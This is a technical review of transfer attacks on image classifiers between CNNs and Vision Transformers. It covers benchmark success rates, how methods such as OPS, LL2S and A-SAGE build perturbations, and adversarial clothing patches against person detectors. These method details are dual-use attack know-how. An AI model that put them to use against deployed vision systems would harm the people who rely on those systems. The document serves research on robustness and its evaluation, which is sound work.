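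Ming and colleagues adjusted the gradients in one component of ViT-B/16's layers at a time. The attack success rate on CNNs was 43.3% when they adjusted only the attention gradients, 40.7% for the query, key and value computation, and 39.5% for the feed-forward network. Adjusting all three gave 54.1%. Attention is the most important component to adjust, as PNA had suggested, but only by a narrow margin. The gradients that don't transfer to CNNs seem to be spread throughout the transformer.

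### Why the published scores can't be ranked

The comparison in the last table favours ATT somewhat, because Ming and colleagues tuned its settings for each surrogate but kept the other methods' original settings. They may also have run a weaker version of PatchOut, because they describe 130 as the number of patches dropped, while Wei and colleagues kept 130 of the 196 patches and dropped 66.

Baseline results vary even more between papers. Ming and colleagues report a 42.3% success rate for TGR from ViT-B to Inception v4, while Wang, Mo and colleagues report 11.2%. Both groups used ε = 16/255 and ten steps. The first group added momentum to TGR and the second apparently did not, which may account for much of the difference. They also used different images and possibly different trained copies of the models.

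The results also depend on the choice of victims. Ma and colleagues averaged over ViT-S, ViT-B, ViT-L, TNT and Swin, while the SGM results cover ConViT-B, TNT-S and Visformer-S. MIG's 63.0% and the 73.3% for RFA with SGM on Visformer-S come from different surrogates, victims and numbers of steps, so comparing them doesn't show which attack is stronger. A proper comparison requires running all the methods on the same models and images, as the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 did.

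## 2025 and 2026: common benchmarks and much higher transfer

In a benchmark published in February 2026, Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred transfer attacks with a common setup. They made most of the adversarial images on a ResNet-50 and tested them on three other CNNs and four transformers (a plain ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The tests used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, with ε = 16/255, and the untargeted iterative attacks ran for ten steps.

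The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with VGG-16 to show how the same images did on another CNN.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| DeCoWA | 98.7 | 59.8 | 75.6 |
| L2T | 95.1 | 63.2 | 86.4 |
| MEF | 95.3 | 68.4 | 88.3 |
| DRA | 96.8 | 75.3 | 86.4 |
| OPS | 98.8 | 90.6 | 96.3 |

OPS images made on ResNet-50 fooled the ViT nine times in ten. An easier test doesn't explain this, since MI-FGSM's 14.5% falls between the 23.8% that Mahmood and colleagues measured for this pair of architectures and the 6.2% that Yu and colleagues measured, at nearly the same budget. I-FGSM may have had no effect on the ViT, because these rates include the ViT's ordinary errors, and a ViT-B/16 misclassified 9.3% of similar clean photographs in tests by Benz and colleagues.

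The gap between the two architectures also narrowed. MI-FGSM's success rate was 43.4 percentage points higher on VGG-16 than on the ViT, while OPS's was only 8.2 points higher. Some of the narrowing occurred because the rate on VGG-16 can't rise much further. But the five strongest attacks in the table all fooled VGG-16 between 95% and 99% of the time, so they differ mainly in how well they transfer to transformers.

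At these rates, a mixed ensemble loses most of the protection it seemed to offer in 2021. If a defender picked ResNet-50 or the ViT at random and the attacker had only ResNet-50, MI-FGSM images would succeed 57.2% of the time and OPS images 95.2%.

The benchmark also allows a direct comparison of some older attacks. SSM fooled the ViT 50.7% of the time, MIG 24.8% and SGM 18.9%. In its own paper, MIG had fooled a ViT-B 62.5% of the time, using a different source CNN and 25 steps instead of ten. MIG's benchmark scores are close to those of SIM, an older attack which uses scaled copies of the image. SIM fooled the ViT 24.5% of the time, and both attacks averaged 47.9% over all 13 models and defences. This supports the view that MIG works mostly by averaging over darker copies of the image.

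Three of the stronger attacks are new to this report. Learning to Transform (L2T), introduced in *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), chooses a new combination of image transformations at each step instead of using the same kind throughout. Maximin Expected Flatness (MEF) looks for an image whose neighbours also have a high loss. A slight mismatch between the surrogate's loss and the victim's can make an image at a narrow peak ineffective, but it matters less on a broad plateau. The Distribution Relevant Attack (DRA) fine-tunes the surrogate before the attack so that its gradients better match the directions in which an image becomes less typical of its category.

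Wang and colleagues warn against ranking such different methods directly, because an attacker can often combine them. For instance, one attack could use both MEF, which changes the search, and L2T, which changes the image.

### How OPS works

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduce Operator-Perturbation-based Stochastic optimization (OPS) in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*. Like Dong and colleagues, they compare creating an adversarial example to training a classifier. Developers often add altered copies of training images to keep a classifier from overfitting, so by analogy an attacker would want altered copies of the surrogate.

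It's hard to alter a trained network directly without harming its performance, but putting a fixed image transformation in front of it gives a mathematically different network. The attacker can therefore get many models from one surrogate f by transforming the input, which gives f(op(x)), or by adding random noise δ, which gives f(x + δ). OPS does both at once.

At each step, the attacker computes the gradient for the current image, then draws N_e random noise patterns. For each of these the attacker draws N_p transformations and computes a gradient through each. The average is

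$$\bar g=\frac{1}{N_eN_p+1}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x_t),y)+\sum_{\delta}\sum_{op}\nabla_x L\big(f(op(x_t+\delta)),y\big)\right).$$

The attacker adds the normalised average to a running sum, as in MI-FGSM, and takes a sign step.

The transformations include common training augmentations, scaling the image as in SIM, and random resizing with padding. OPS applies them singly or in chains of two, three or four, and its pool has equal numbers of each length. It draws the noise from ranges that extend between 0.5ε and 3ε in either direction, so with ε = 16/255 the noise can shift a pixel value by up to 48 levels. OPS uses this noise only to compute the gradient, and the finished perturbation stays within 16 levels.

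Guo and colleagues justify the method by arguing that the victim lies close to the surrogate in the space of all classifiers. They define the distance between two classifiers as the difference between their average losses:

$$d(h_1,h_2)=\left|F(h_1)-F(h_2)\right|,\qquad F(h)=\int L(h(x),y)\,p(x)\,dx.$$

By this definition, any two accurate classifiers are close together, and two with the same average loss have a distance of zero even if they misclassify completely different images. The definition therefore can't explain why transforming a CNN's input should produce gradients that work on a ViT, which leaves OPS's results as the evidence for it.

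### Idea or computation?

Most of the computation in an attack goes into gradients. Over T steps, OPS computes T(N_eN_p + 1) gradients per image, while MI-FGSM computes T, or ten in these tests. Guo and colleagues measured how success on a ViT changed with the number of samples, using ResNet-18 as the surrogate and N_e = N_p.

| N_e and N_p | Gradients per image | Success on the ViT (%) |
|---|---|---|
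| 5 | 260 | 58.7 |
| 10 | 1,010 | 71.2 |
| 15 | 2,260 | 74.6 |
| 20 | 4,010 | 75.3 |
| 25 | 6,260 | 75.0 |
| 30 | 9,010 | 76.3 |

OPS's default setting, with five samples of each kind, already needs 26 times as many gradients as MI-FGSM. It beat the best competing attack on the ViT, DeCoWA, by only 2.6 points (58.7% against 56.1%), and L2T reached 51.6%. Most of OPS's lead comes from the larger settings. Going from 260 to 1,010 gradients added 12.5 points, but the next 8,000 gradients added only 5.1.

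The competing attacks ran at the settings from their own papers, so this comparison doesn't show how well DeCoWA or L2T would do with thousands of gradients per image. Testing that would best separate the effect of OPS's idea from the effect of its computation. Another useful test would run OPS with only the noise or only the transformations, using the same total computation.

Computation can't be the whole explanation, though. Computing the same gradient 900 times adds no information, so the extra samples help only because OPS makes them different from one another. Earlier results with I-FGSM also showed that more steps on an unaltered surrogate can make transfer worse.

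Guo and colleagues plotted success against running time and found that, at short running times, two older attacks succeeded more often than OPS: DIM, which randomly resizes and pads the image, and DEM, which averages over several such copies. They explain that most of the transformations in OPS's pool are less effective than resizing and padding, and that a small sample may miss the good ones. OPS can reach a higher success rate than resizing and padding alone, but it needs many samples to do so.

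Wang and colleagues leave the detailed settings for each attack to their code and don't state how much computation the benchmark's 90.6% required. Seven attacks appear in both studies, and their success on the ViT was between 3.6 and 17.6 points higher in the benchmark, where the surrogate was ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-18. The benchmark figure for OPS is 14.3 points above its result with 9,010 gradients, which is within that range, but 31.9 points above its result with 260. The benchmark therefore probably used one of the settings with more gradients.

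*The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) tries to improve the search itself by changing the step rule in OPS. MI-FGSM's sign step moves every pixel value by the same amount, however small its running sum of gradients. The new rule keeps the size of that sum and multiplies it by a separate factor for each pixel value. These factors can shrink but never grow during the attack. The sampling loop is unchanged, so each step still takes N_eN_p + 1 gradients.

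*Improving Adversarial Transferability with Local Perturbation Augmentation* (Mi, 2026) proposes LPAA, an attack that builds several smaller search spaces from local perturbations instead of following one gradient path for the whole perturbation. This should make the search less likely to get stuck in a poor local optimum. *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) criticises the standard formulation more broadly, because attackers usually optimise only the perturbation, from a given starting point and on a given surrogate, and so ignore how these variables affect one another.

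### Weak baselines in earlier papers

New attacks often look good because their inventors compared them with weak ones. Wang and colleagues point out that several gradient-based attacks do worse than VMI-FGSM, a 2021 method that corrects each gradient using gradients from nearby points. AdaMSI-FGM, from 2024, averaged 39.9% over all models and defences, against 52.7% for VMI-FGSM.

The problem is worse when the victim is a ViT. VMI-FGSM fooled the ViT 31.9% of the time, and 14 of the 21 later gradient-based attacks in the benchmark had lower rates. Among attacks that transform the image, DEM, from 2020, fooled the ViT 48.2% of the time, and seven of the 15 later ones did worse. Progress was therefore much less steady than the papers, each reporting an improvement, would suggest.

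Wang and colleagues also found that several papers had compared attacks that transform the image with purely gradient-based ones. This makes it easy to report an improvement, since transforming the image usually helps transfer more. A later attack that transfers less well than VMI-FGSM may still be useful if it needs fewer gradients. The benchmark fixes the number of steps but not the number of gradients in each, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much computation each attack needs.

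The choice of pretrained weights can also distort results. Torchvision, a widely used software library, has released new ResNet weights that were trained with stronger augmentation and are more robust than the old ones. Two papers can therefore both use "ResNet-50" and attack quite different networks, which may help explain why earlier rates for the same pair of architectures varied so much.

The other detail is rounding. Steps of 1.6 levels produce fractional pixel values, but ordinary image files store whole numbers. Some studies test the unrounded values, which an attacker couldn't submit as a normal picture. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images as PNG or JPG before testing them.

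### Four CNNs as surrogates

Wang and colleagues tested whether several CNNs make a better surrogate for a ViT than one, by attacking ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3 together. With the four networks weighted equally, the images fooled each of them at least 99.4% of the time but the ViT only 32.2% of the time. The ViT rate is about twice what MI-FGSM achieves using ResNet-50 alone, but far below what OPS achieves using that same single network.

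Swin was easier to fool, at 65.3%. The plain ViT was the hardest of the four transformers to fool for nearly all attacks that used CNN surrogates. LTP, which trains a separate network to produce perturbations, fooled Visformer 98.4% of the time and the ViT 53.5%. A high success rate on transformers can therefore depend heavily on which ones the researchers tested, especially when they include hybrids such as Visformer.

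More elaborate ways of combining the four CNNs hardly helped. Wang and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that attacks which adjust the models' weights or regularise their gradients outperform a plain average.

| Attack on the four CNNs | ViT | Swin | Average over all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 32.2 | 65.3 | 66.8 |
| SVRE | 31.5 | 67.4 | 66.2 |
| AdaEA | 32.1 | 65.1 | 67.1 |
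| CWA | 23.9 | 49.9 | 59.7 |
| SMER | 33.0 | 68.7 | 65.3 |
| MBA | 53.7 | 82.1 | 74.1 |

Only MBA did much better on the ViT. It fine-tunes a surrogate once and then samples many slightly different versions of its weights. Like OPS, it relies on many variants instead of a few separately designed CNNs. The four CNNs may be so similar that averaging over them still leaves features a ViT doesn't share.

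### Choosing the wrong label

Targeted attacks are still much harder. Wang and colleagues ran them for 300 steps instead of ten. The table shows the most successful attack on the ViT in each category, with success rates in per cent.

| Kind of attack | Best on the ViT | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transforms the image | L2T | 80.5 | 41.5 | 84.3 |
| Trains a generator | M3D | 89.2 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
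| Changes the objective | CFM | 54.2 | 21.6 | 46.0 |
| Uses an ensemble | SASD-WS | 82.2 | 18.3 | 41.8 |

L2T beat every method designed for targeted attacks, though it was not designed for them itself. The Everywhere Attack was the best image-transforming method designed for targeted attacks, but it fooled the ViT only 23.0% of the time and VGG-16 64.2% of the time, well below L2T on both. In their commentary, Wang and colleagues nevertheless call it the best of the methods that transform the image.

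OPS lost its lead, with 13.0% on the ViT and 24.8% on Swin. It produced the target label on its own surrogate only 84.4% of the time, compared with 100% for L2T. Heavy noise and long chains of transformations may make it easier to destroy evidence for the correct label than to build evidence for one particular wrong one.

Oddly, OPS is listed in the same row as reaching its target on 45.2% of images with an adversarially trained model as victim, but on only 19.7% with the undefended VGG-16. All the other attacks in the targeted tables stayed below 1% on the adversarially trained model. The 45.2% looks more like an untargeted error rate, so it is worth checking before anyone uses it as evidence of a strong targeted attack.

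### Surrogates trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training is the standard defence against adversarial examples. It trains the weights θ on perturbed images by solving

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\left(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\right)\right].$$

For each training image, the inner part looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed image.

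Models trained this way are still hard to fool with an untargeted attack. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, OPS fooled one such model 60.9% of the time, but even I-FGSM fooled it 39.7% of the time. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images, so a large part of both figures probably comes from images the model would misclassify without an attack. DRA outperformed OPS on this model, at 70.8%.

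Such a model can also be an unusually good surrogate. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 architectures, including CNNs and ViTs. To save computation, they repeated each batch of images several times and used each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. They took the normally trained versions from a public library.

The transfer test used four small surrogates (three CNNs and ViT-Tiny/16) and eight larger victims, each in a normal and an adversarially trained version. The attack was MIG at ε = 16/255 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the victims' average accuracy in per cent, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

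| Surrogates | Normally trained victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 32.9 | 48.1 |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6 | 13.2 |

Adversarially trained surrogates gave stronger attacks on both kinds of victim, by 34.9 points when the victims were also adversarially trained but only 6.3 points when they were not. Comparisons across a row are less reliable because the two groups of victims probably started with different accuracy on clean images.

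Awad and colleagues report the same advantage from CNN to ViT and from ViT to CNN, but only in a graph without printed values. Each version of the test had only one ViT among the surrogates and one among the victims, so the CNN-to-ViT result comes from three pairs of architectures for each combination of training methods. The normally trained models also came with their own training recipes, so adversarial training may not have been the only difference.

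Still, the result agrees with DRA's success and with the earlier results for RFA, in which changing a CNN's parameters helped transfer to transformers more than changing the backward pass. It also gives attackers an easy option, because a robust model published to help others defend their systems may be a better surrogate for attacking those systems.

### From transformer to CNN

Attacks in the opposite direction have improved as well. Wang and colleagues ran a group of transformer-specific attacks on a ViT and tested the images on all four CNNs. Success rates for some of them, in per cent, were:

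| Attack on the ViT | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MobileNet v2 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNA with PatchOut | 47.3 | 69.3 | 62.7 | 53.9 |
| TGR | 57.9 | 80.3 | 76.1 | 61.4 |
| ATT | 61.1 | 79.7 | 76.4 | 63.0 |
| LL2S | 76.8 | 90.1 | 91.3 | 79.1 |

LL2S, from 2025, exploits redundancy in the ViT. Many of the network's computations overlap, so the attacker can alter some of them and still get useful gradients. LL2S makes the attention weights sparser, permutes the attention heads, and changes the tokens and the small networks after attention. An online learning procedure coordinates these changes. Like OPS, LL2S gives the attacker many variants of one surrogate, but it does so by altering the inside of the network instead of the input.

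The best rate from the ViT to ResNet-50 is now 76.8%, lower than the best rate in the other direction, 90.6%. The two rates come from different attacks, so this doesn't mean the asymmetry of 2021 has reversed. OPS needs nothing specific to a CNN, so running it on the ViT with the same number of gradients would be the obvious check.

A-SAGE is another attack that starts from a transformer. Despite the name, it's a different method from SAGA, which Zheng, Li and Liu (2026), in *Manipulating the Mind’s Eye*, use as one of their baselines. A-SAGE tries to change the label and also to falsify the heatmap that is supposed to show which parts of the picture led to it. It minimises

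$$L_{total}=L_{class}+0.4\,L_{attn}+0.6\,L_{lrp}.$$

L_class lowers the model's confidence in the correct label. L_attn is the negative of the average entropy of the attention weights. For one token i, the entropy is

$$H_i=-\sum_j a_{ij}\log_2 a_{ij},$$

which is 0 if the token attends to a single other token and about 7.6 if it attends equally to all 197. Minimising L_attn therefore spreads attention more evenly. The last term uses a heatmap computed by layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides responsibility for the output among the patches. It lowers the relevance of the patches that mattered most in the clean image and raises that of the background.

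With CaiT-S as the surrogate and ε = 16/255, A-SAGE fooled ViT-B 79.4% of the time and ResNet-50 49.7%. Zheng and colleagues used only images that every model had classified correctly, so these figures don't include ordinary errors. The 49.7% is not especially high for transfer from a transformer to a CNN, since ATT, with the similar CaiT-S/24 as surrogate, had averaged 75.4% against four other CNNs.

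The method attacks attention directly, while PNA improves transfer by leaving out the gradient through attention. A ResNet has no attention to spread, and the transfer rate alone doesn't show how much the attention term contributed beyond the ordinary classification loss.

### Patches meant for clothing

All of these attacks change every part of the image slightly. An adversarial patch covers one area and can change the pixels there by any amount, and an attacker could print one on a shirt. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) tested whether a patch attack designed for a CNN-based person detector also works on ViTs.

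They fine-tuned four ViT-B/16 models to decide whether a picture contains a person. They then optimised patches under random rotation, scaling, lighting and simulated creases in cloth. The success rate is the share of person images that the model labelled "non-person" with the patch in place.

| Pre-training of the ViT | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k, with labels | 40.0 |
| DINOv3 | 65.2 |
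| ImageNet-1k, with labels | 66.4 |
| DINO (ImageNet-1k, without labels) | 99.97 |

Cools and colleagues conclude that patches transfer from CNNs to ViTs, but their description of the experiment leaves this in doubt. The introduction describes making patches on YOLOv5, a CNN-based detector, and applying them to the ViTs. But the method section describes adapting the attack to ViT classifiers, and the results list a separate number of training steps for each target ViT. If they optimised each patch on its target ViT, only the attack method was carried over from CNNs, and the success rates are for white-box attacks, not transfer.

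The study also didn't compare its patches with harmless ones, such as random noise, so even the 99.97% can't be attributed to the pattern on the patch. During testing, the patches were 30 to 60% of the size of the original image and appeared in random positions, so some may simply have hidden the person. Cools and colleagues leave tests of harmless patches and printed patches to future work.

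## What transfer shows about shared weaknesses

A perturbation computed from a CNN alone can also make a ViT misclassify the image. This suggests that the two models share a weakness, because the perturbation seems to have altered something both rely on.

For a given photograph, let A_C be the set of images within ε of it that the CNN misclassifies, and A_V the set that the ViT misclassifies. A successful transfer attack finds an image in A_C ∩ A_V, so the two sets overlap. But "shared weakness" usually means that both models misclassify the image for the same reason, which the overlap doesn't prove. The sets could also overlap because the perturbation damaged the picture, or because it happened to cause each model to fail in a different way.

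### Plain damage to the image

The obvious control is random noise of the same size, which moves each of n pixel values up or down by ε at random. If the victim's gradient is g, then to a first approximation this noise leaves the victim's loss unchanged on average, with a standard deviation of ε‖g‖₂, while a white-box FGSM step raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁. If all entries of g are equally large, the typical effect of noise is 1/√n of the white-box effect, or 1/388 for an image with 150,528 values. If only a tenth of the entries are nonzero and those are equally large, it is 1/123. By the earlier one-step estimate, matching the signs of 55% of the gradient's entries gives a tenth of the white-box effect, so even slight agreement between two gradients raises the loss far more than noise typically does.

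In the few available measurements, noise hardly affected the networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested, and it did not fool the ImageNet BiT on any image in the federated-learning experiments. But researchers don't always include a noise control. The universal-perturbation tests by Benz and colleagues, for example, compare CNN patterns with clean images, not with noise.

FGSM can serve as a rough substitute for noise because it changes almost every pixel value by the full ε, making its perturbations about as large as the budget allows. In tests by Mahmood and colleagues, FGSM images generated on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B-16 only 22.2% of the time. Perturbation size alone therefore can't explain why OPS succeeds much more often against a ViT at nearly the same budget.

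The shape of the perturbation could still matter. Broad patches of changed brightness may hide an object better than fine noise of the same strength, and a classifier that fails to recognize a half-hidden object has no special flaw. A stricter control would subtract the perturbation δ instead of adding it. The image x − δ differs from the original by the same amount as x + δ, in the same places and at the same frequencies. If δ works by reducing the evidence for the correct label, −δ should cause far fewer errors. If the ViT fails about equally often on x + δ and x − δ, the perturbation is probably obscuring the picture.

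Researchers choose an attack's settings partly by checking how well it fools models such as ViTs. This probably inflates transfer rates only slightly, because a few settings can't encode a separate perturbation for every photograph. A bigger concern is that the convolutional network and the ViT have usually learned from the same photographs with the same labels, so a weakness they share may come from the data rather than from similarities in their designs.

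### The same mistake or a different one

If two models fail for the same reason, they should tend to give the same wrong label. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, used this to divide up the transfer rate. They took images that both models classified correctly when clean, and whose adversarial version x′ received a wrong label y₁ from the surrogate. For a victim F₂ and correct label y,

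$$\Pr[F_2(x')\ne y]=\Pr[F_2(x')=y_1]+\Pr[F_2(x')\notin\{y,y_1\}].$$

The right-hand side adds the rate of "same mistakes" to the rate of "different mistakes".

Waseda and colleagues ran the test on CNNs and fully connected networks, using three ten-class image datasets. The victim usually made the same mistake as the source model, and pairs of models with more transfer also made more of the same mistakes, with a correlation above 0.99. Larger perturbations produced more of the same mistakes but did not reduce the number of different ones. Even when two networks had the same architecture and starting weights, the victim made a different mistake about 20% of the time under a one-step targeted attack on one of the datasets.

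If an attack is untargeted, a high rate of matching errors is weaker evidence of a shared weakness than it looks, because any two classifiers that misclassify a cat are more likely to call it a dog than a truck, whatever the cause. Targeted attacks avoid most of this problem when the attacker picks the wrong label at random. In one such test on CIFAR-10, Waseda and colleagues made adversarial images using ResNet-18 and tried them on VGG-16. Of the images that fooled ResNet-18, 676 also fooled VGG-16, and 426 of these (63%) received the same wrong label from both models, compared with the 11% expected from random choice among the nine wrong labels.

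Another test used photographs of aircraft in 100 categories, such as different models of Boeing. With targeted attacks from ResNet-18 to VGG-16, 6.0% to 9.8% of VGG-16's mistakes matched ResNet-18's, compared with about 1% by chance. So the perturbations carried information about a specific label, though most of the mistakes still differed.

None of these networks was a ViT, but targeted attacks in the 2026 benchmark provide similar evidence for one. The ViT gave the attacker's chosen label, one of 1,000 possible labels, to 41.5% of the L2T images made on a CNN. Neither noise nor general damage to the images could produce that result. At least some perturbations therefore contain a pattern that a CNN and a ViT both classify as the same wrong category.

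#### One image, two different causes

Two models can also misclassify the same image for unrelated reasons. Waseda and colleagues built a white-box attack that leads each model to its own wrong label, by minimising the sum of the targeted losses:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_p<\epsilon}\;\sum_i L\left(F_i(x'),y_i^{tar}\right).$$

On two of the three image sets, the attack made both models predict their separate, randomly chosen labels more than 90% of the time. For example, ResNet-18 could classify an altered photograph of a bird as a frog, while VGG-16 classified the same photograph as a ship.

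Waseda and colleagues then trained new networks on these images, using the labels chosen for one of the two models, and tested the networks on ordinary photographs. With images made against ResNet-18 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a new VGG-16 reached 53.9% accuracy when trained on ResNet-18's wrong labels and 71.0% when trained on VGG-16's. The images therefore contained useful patterns for two different categories at once. A new ResNet-18 reached 51.3% with its own architecture's labels but only 10.2% with VGG-16's, which is no better than guessing. They count this as above chance, but it looks more like ResNet-18 couldn't learn the patterns that fooled VGG-16, or like the training run failed.

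This attack had access to both models, so it doesn't show that accidental combinations of this kind are common in transfer attacks. It does show that an image can fool two models without exploiting anything they share. To tell the cases apart, researchers have to look beyond whether the victim was wrong. Gu and colleagues describe two measures for this, from work by Liang and others in 2021. One divides the damage from the transferred perturbation by the damage from a white-box attack on the same victim:

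$$\alpha_1=\frac{\ell\left(f_t(x),\,f_t(x+\delta_s)\right)}{\ell\left(f_t(x),\,f_t(x+\delta_t)\right)}.$$

Here f_t is the victim, ℓ measures how far its output moves, and δ_s and δ_t are perturbations made on the surrogate and the victim. The other measure compares the directions in which the two models' outputs move. Using α₁ would also help with the asymmetry between CNNs and ViTs, because it accounts for the fact that some victims are easier to fool with any attack.

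### When transfer fails

A failed transfer attack finds an image that fools the CNN but not the ViT. Any of the other images that fool the CNN might still fool the ViT. To conclude that the models have separate weaknesses, one would have to show that no image fools both, and no single search can do that.

SAGA shows directly that, for most of the ImageNet photographs tested, some altered versions fool both the convolutional network and the ViT. Later transfer attacks found such images without using the ViT. In the 2026 benchmark, the success rate from ResNet-50 to the same ViT ranged from 7.5% with I-FGSM to 90.6% with OPS. Both models stayed the same across attacks, so the low rate was due to how I-FGSM searches for images.

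Yu and colleagues had already found that success rates varied considerably with the attack used, although all their rates on ViTs were low. The table gives success rates in per cent for images made on ResNet-50. LinBP skips the network's nonlinear steps when it passes the gradient back.

| Victim | PGD | DIM | SGM | LinBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.9 | 76.3 | 85.4 | 91.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 13.4 | 9.5 |
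| ViT-L/16 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 2.7 |
| Swin-B | 2.9 | 8.8 | 14.6 | 11.3 |

In the other direction, from ViT-B/16 to ResNet-50, DIM raised the rate from 10.2% to 36.7%. The best attack also depends on the victim model, since LinBP beat SGM on VGG-16 but lost to it on all three transformers. Yu and colleagues conclude that no single adversarial example transfers to all the popular models. This fits their results for the 12 attacks they tried in 2023, but those results can't rule out such an example.

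Failed transfer does not prove that two models have different weaknesses, because transfer can fail even between very similar models. In 2019, Nakkiran built adversarial examples that fooled one network but not another with the same architecture and training data.

However, two models can both be vulnerable without sharing weaknesses. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) constructed cases in which attacks don't transfer between two such models. In one, they added an artificial pattern, based on a rule that a linear model can't express, to images of digits. A linear and a quadratic model trained on these images learned different features, and attacks could fool either model but not both. But for ordinary models, they estimated that the adversarial examples around an image extend in about 25 independent directions, and that two models share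 a significant part of this space.

### What could carry a perturbation across

Researchers have offered several explanations for transfer, and these make different predictions for CNNs and ViTs.

| Explanation | CNN to ViT | ViT to CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile features from the same data | Works as far as the ViT uses the CNN's features | Works as far as the CNN uses the ViT's features |
| Frequency | Weak, because the perturbation misses frequencies the ViT uses | Stronger |
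| Gradient alignment | Depends on alignment and the size of the ViT's gradient | Depends on the same alignment and the size of the CNN's gradient |
| Smoothness of the surrogate | Better from a smooth CNN | Better from a smooth ViT |
| Flat regions of the loss | Better if the attack finds a broad peak | The same |
| Shared skip connections | Strong if both models have them | Strong if both models have them |

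#### Features that are useful but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that classifiers use patterns which really do predict the label but which an attacker can easily reverse. They define a feature as a function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

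$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,$$

and robustly useful if it still predicts the label after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A fragile (or "non-robust") feature meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

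To test this, they perturbed each training image until a standard network gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled the image to match. A dog image perturbed slightly towards "cat", for example, was labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. In one version, they chose the wrong label at random. In another, it depended on the original class, so if all dog images were labelled "cat", visible dog features pointed to the wrong label. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

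| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, random wrong label | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, wrong label fixed by class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Every image in these training sets would look mislabeled to a person, but the networks learned enough from the perturbations to classify real photographs. Traces of robust features may have helped a little in the version with random labels, but they can't explain the result with fixed labels, where they mislead the network.

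Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on a relabelled set they had made with ResNet-50. Architectures that learned more from it were also easier to fool with ResNet-50's adversarial examples, as expected if transfer depends on using the same fragile features. The experiment predates the Vision Transformer, but repeating it with a plain ViT would test this directly. The ViT should learn less from ResNet-50's perturbations than another CNN does, at least if a standard attack produced the perturbations.

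This explanation predicts an asymmetry only with an added assumption. If the ViT's features were mostly a subset of the CNN's, an attack on the ViT would alter features that the CNN also uses, while an attack on the CNN would partly target features the ViT doesn't use. That would fit the 2021 ImageNet results but not the CIFAR-100 results, where images made on ordinary ResNets fooled plain ViTs more often than images made on ViTs fooled ResNets. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. For instance, a new network learned nothing useful from Nakkiran's non-transferable perturbations.

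*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises the further objection that fragile features are useful only within one way of training, such as learning from labels or learning to match different views of the same image. Attacks made on models trained one way hardly transferred to models trained another way. If so, the features depend on the training task as well as the photographs. Most of the CNNs and ViTs in transfer studies learned from labels, so on this view they should share features despite their different designs. The high transfer rates of 2026 fit that prediction better than the low rates of 2021 do.

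The features that transfer between architectures may also be robust rather than fragile. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that robust features are more universal, and found that examples made on robust classifiers fooled ordinary ones more often. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) makes a related argument about targeted attacks. Attacks made on slightly robust surrogates change many of the victim's internal features, so they depend less on a few very vulnerable ones that another network might lack. This explanation fits later tests, including some on ViTs, in which robust surrogates helped attackers. If it is right, a successful attack may partly work by adding a faint version of something both models recognise correctly, rather than by exploiting a shared flaw.

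#### Frequency

Shao and colleagues attributed the asymmetry to frequency. In their account, attacks on CNNs change fine detail specific to one network, while attacks on ViTs have to use coarser patterns. Aldahdooh and colleagues examined perturbations with the discrete cosine transform (DCT) and found almost the opposite, with ResNet perturbations concentrated at low (coarse) frequencies and ViT perturbations spread across the whole range. They concluded that a wide spread is associated with robustness, because the attacker has to alter more of the spectrum.

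Both accounts predict that perturbations transfer better from ViTs to CNNs than the other way, so observing this can't confirm either one. In Shao and colleagues' account, a ViT perturbation would transfer because its coarse patterns affect both kinds of model. Aldahdooh and colleagues' account is that it covers the whole spectrum, including the part that matters to a CNN, while a CNN perturbation leaves much of what the ViT uses untouched.

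The DCT evidence also has exceptions. When Aldahdooh and colleagues limited the sum of all pixel changes instead of the largest one, the ResNet perturbations were more widely spread than those for ViT-S-16 and ViT-B-16. With an attack that looks for a small Euclidean change, they were more widely spread than those for T2T-ViT-14, a hybrid. The published heatmaps show perturbations of individual sample images, so it is hard to know how typical they are.

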